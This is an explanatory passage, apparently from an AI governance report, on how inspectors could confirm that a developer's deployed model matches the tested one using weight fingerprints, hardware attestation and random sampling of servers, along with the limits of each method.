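**A cryptographic fingerprint** avoids the need to repeat the training. A standard formula, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The inspector watches the developer calculate the fingerprint of the tested model and keeps the string. It reveals practically nothing about the weights, so the agency can store it without creating a target for thieves. Months later, the inspector can ask for a new calculation on the servers that answer customers and compare the two strings.

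A different fingerprint shows that the weights have changed, but not how. A developer may compress the weights to run them more cheaply, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. Every legitimate update also changes it. The agency would need a record of approved versions and a rule for when a new one needs testing. It would also have to fingerprint the filters and standing instructions around the model, because a developer can change the system's behaviour without touching the weights.

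**Hardware attestation** addresses the risk that the developer calculates the fingerprint of one file but serves customers from another. As in confidential computing, the processor produces a signed statement, but here the inspector requests it, and it covers the weights as well as the software. The inspector sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprints, using a secret key that the chip's maker built in. The random number shows that the statement is new.

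Hardware attestation requires trust in the chip's maker, which may be awkward for a government whose rival controls that company. It also works badly against an opponent with physical access to the machine, which a developer under inspection has. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from sealed areas in recent Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. An inspector could respond with tamper-evident seals, cameras and unannounced visits, much as nuclear inspectors do.

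Attestation also covers only the machines the inspector checks. Suppose a developer has 10,000 machines, and 100 of them secretly run a different model. If the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of missing all 100 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If only one machine runs the different model, perhaps to target a single customer, the chance of missing it is 97 per cent. Customers could remove most of this risk if their own devices required an attestation before sending each prompt, because the developer could not then choose which machines are checked.
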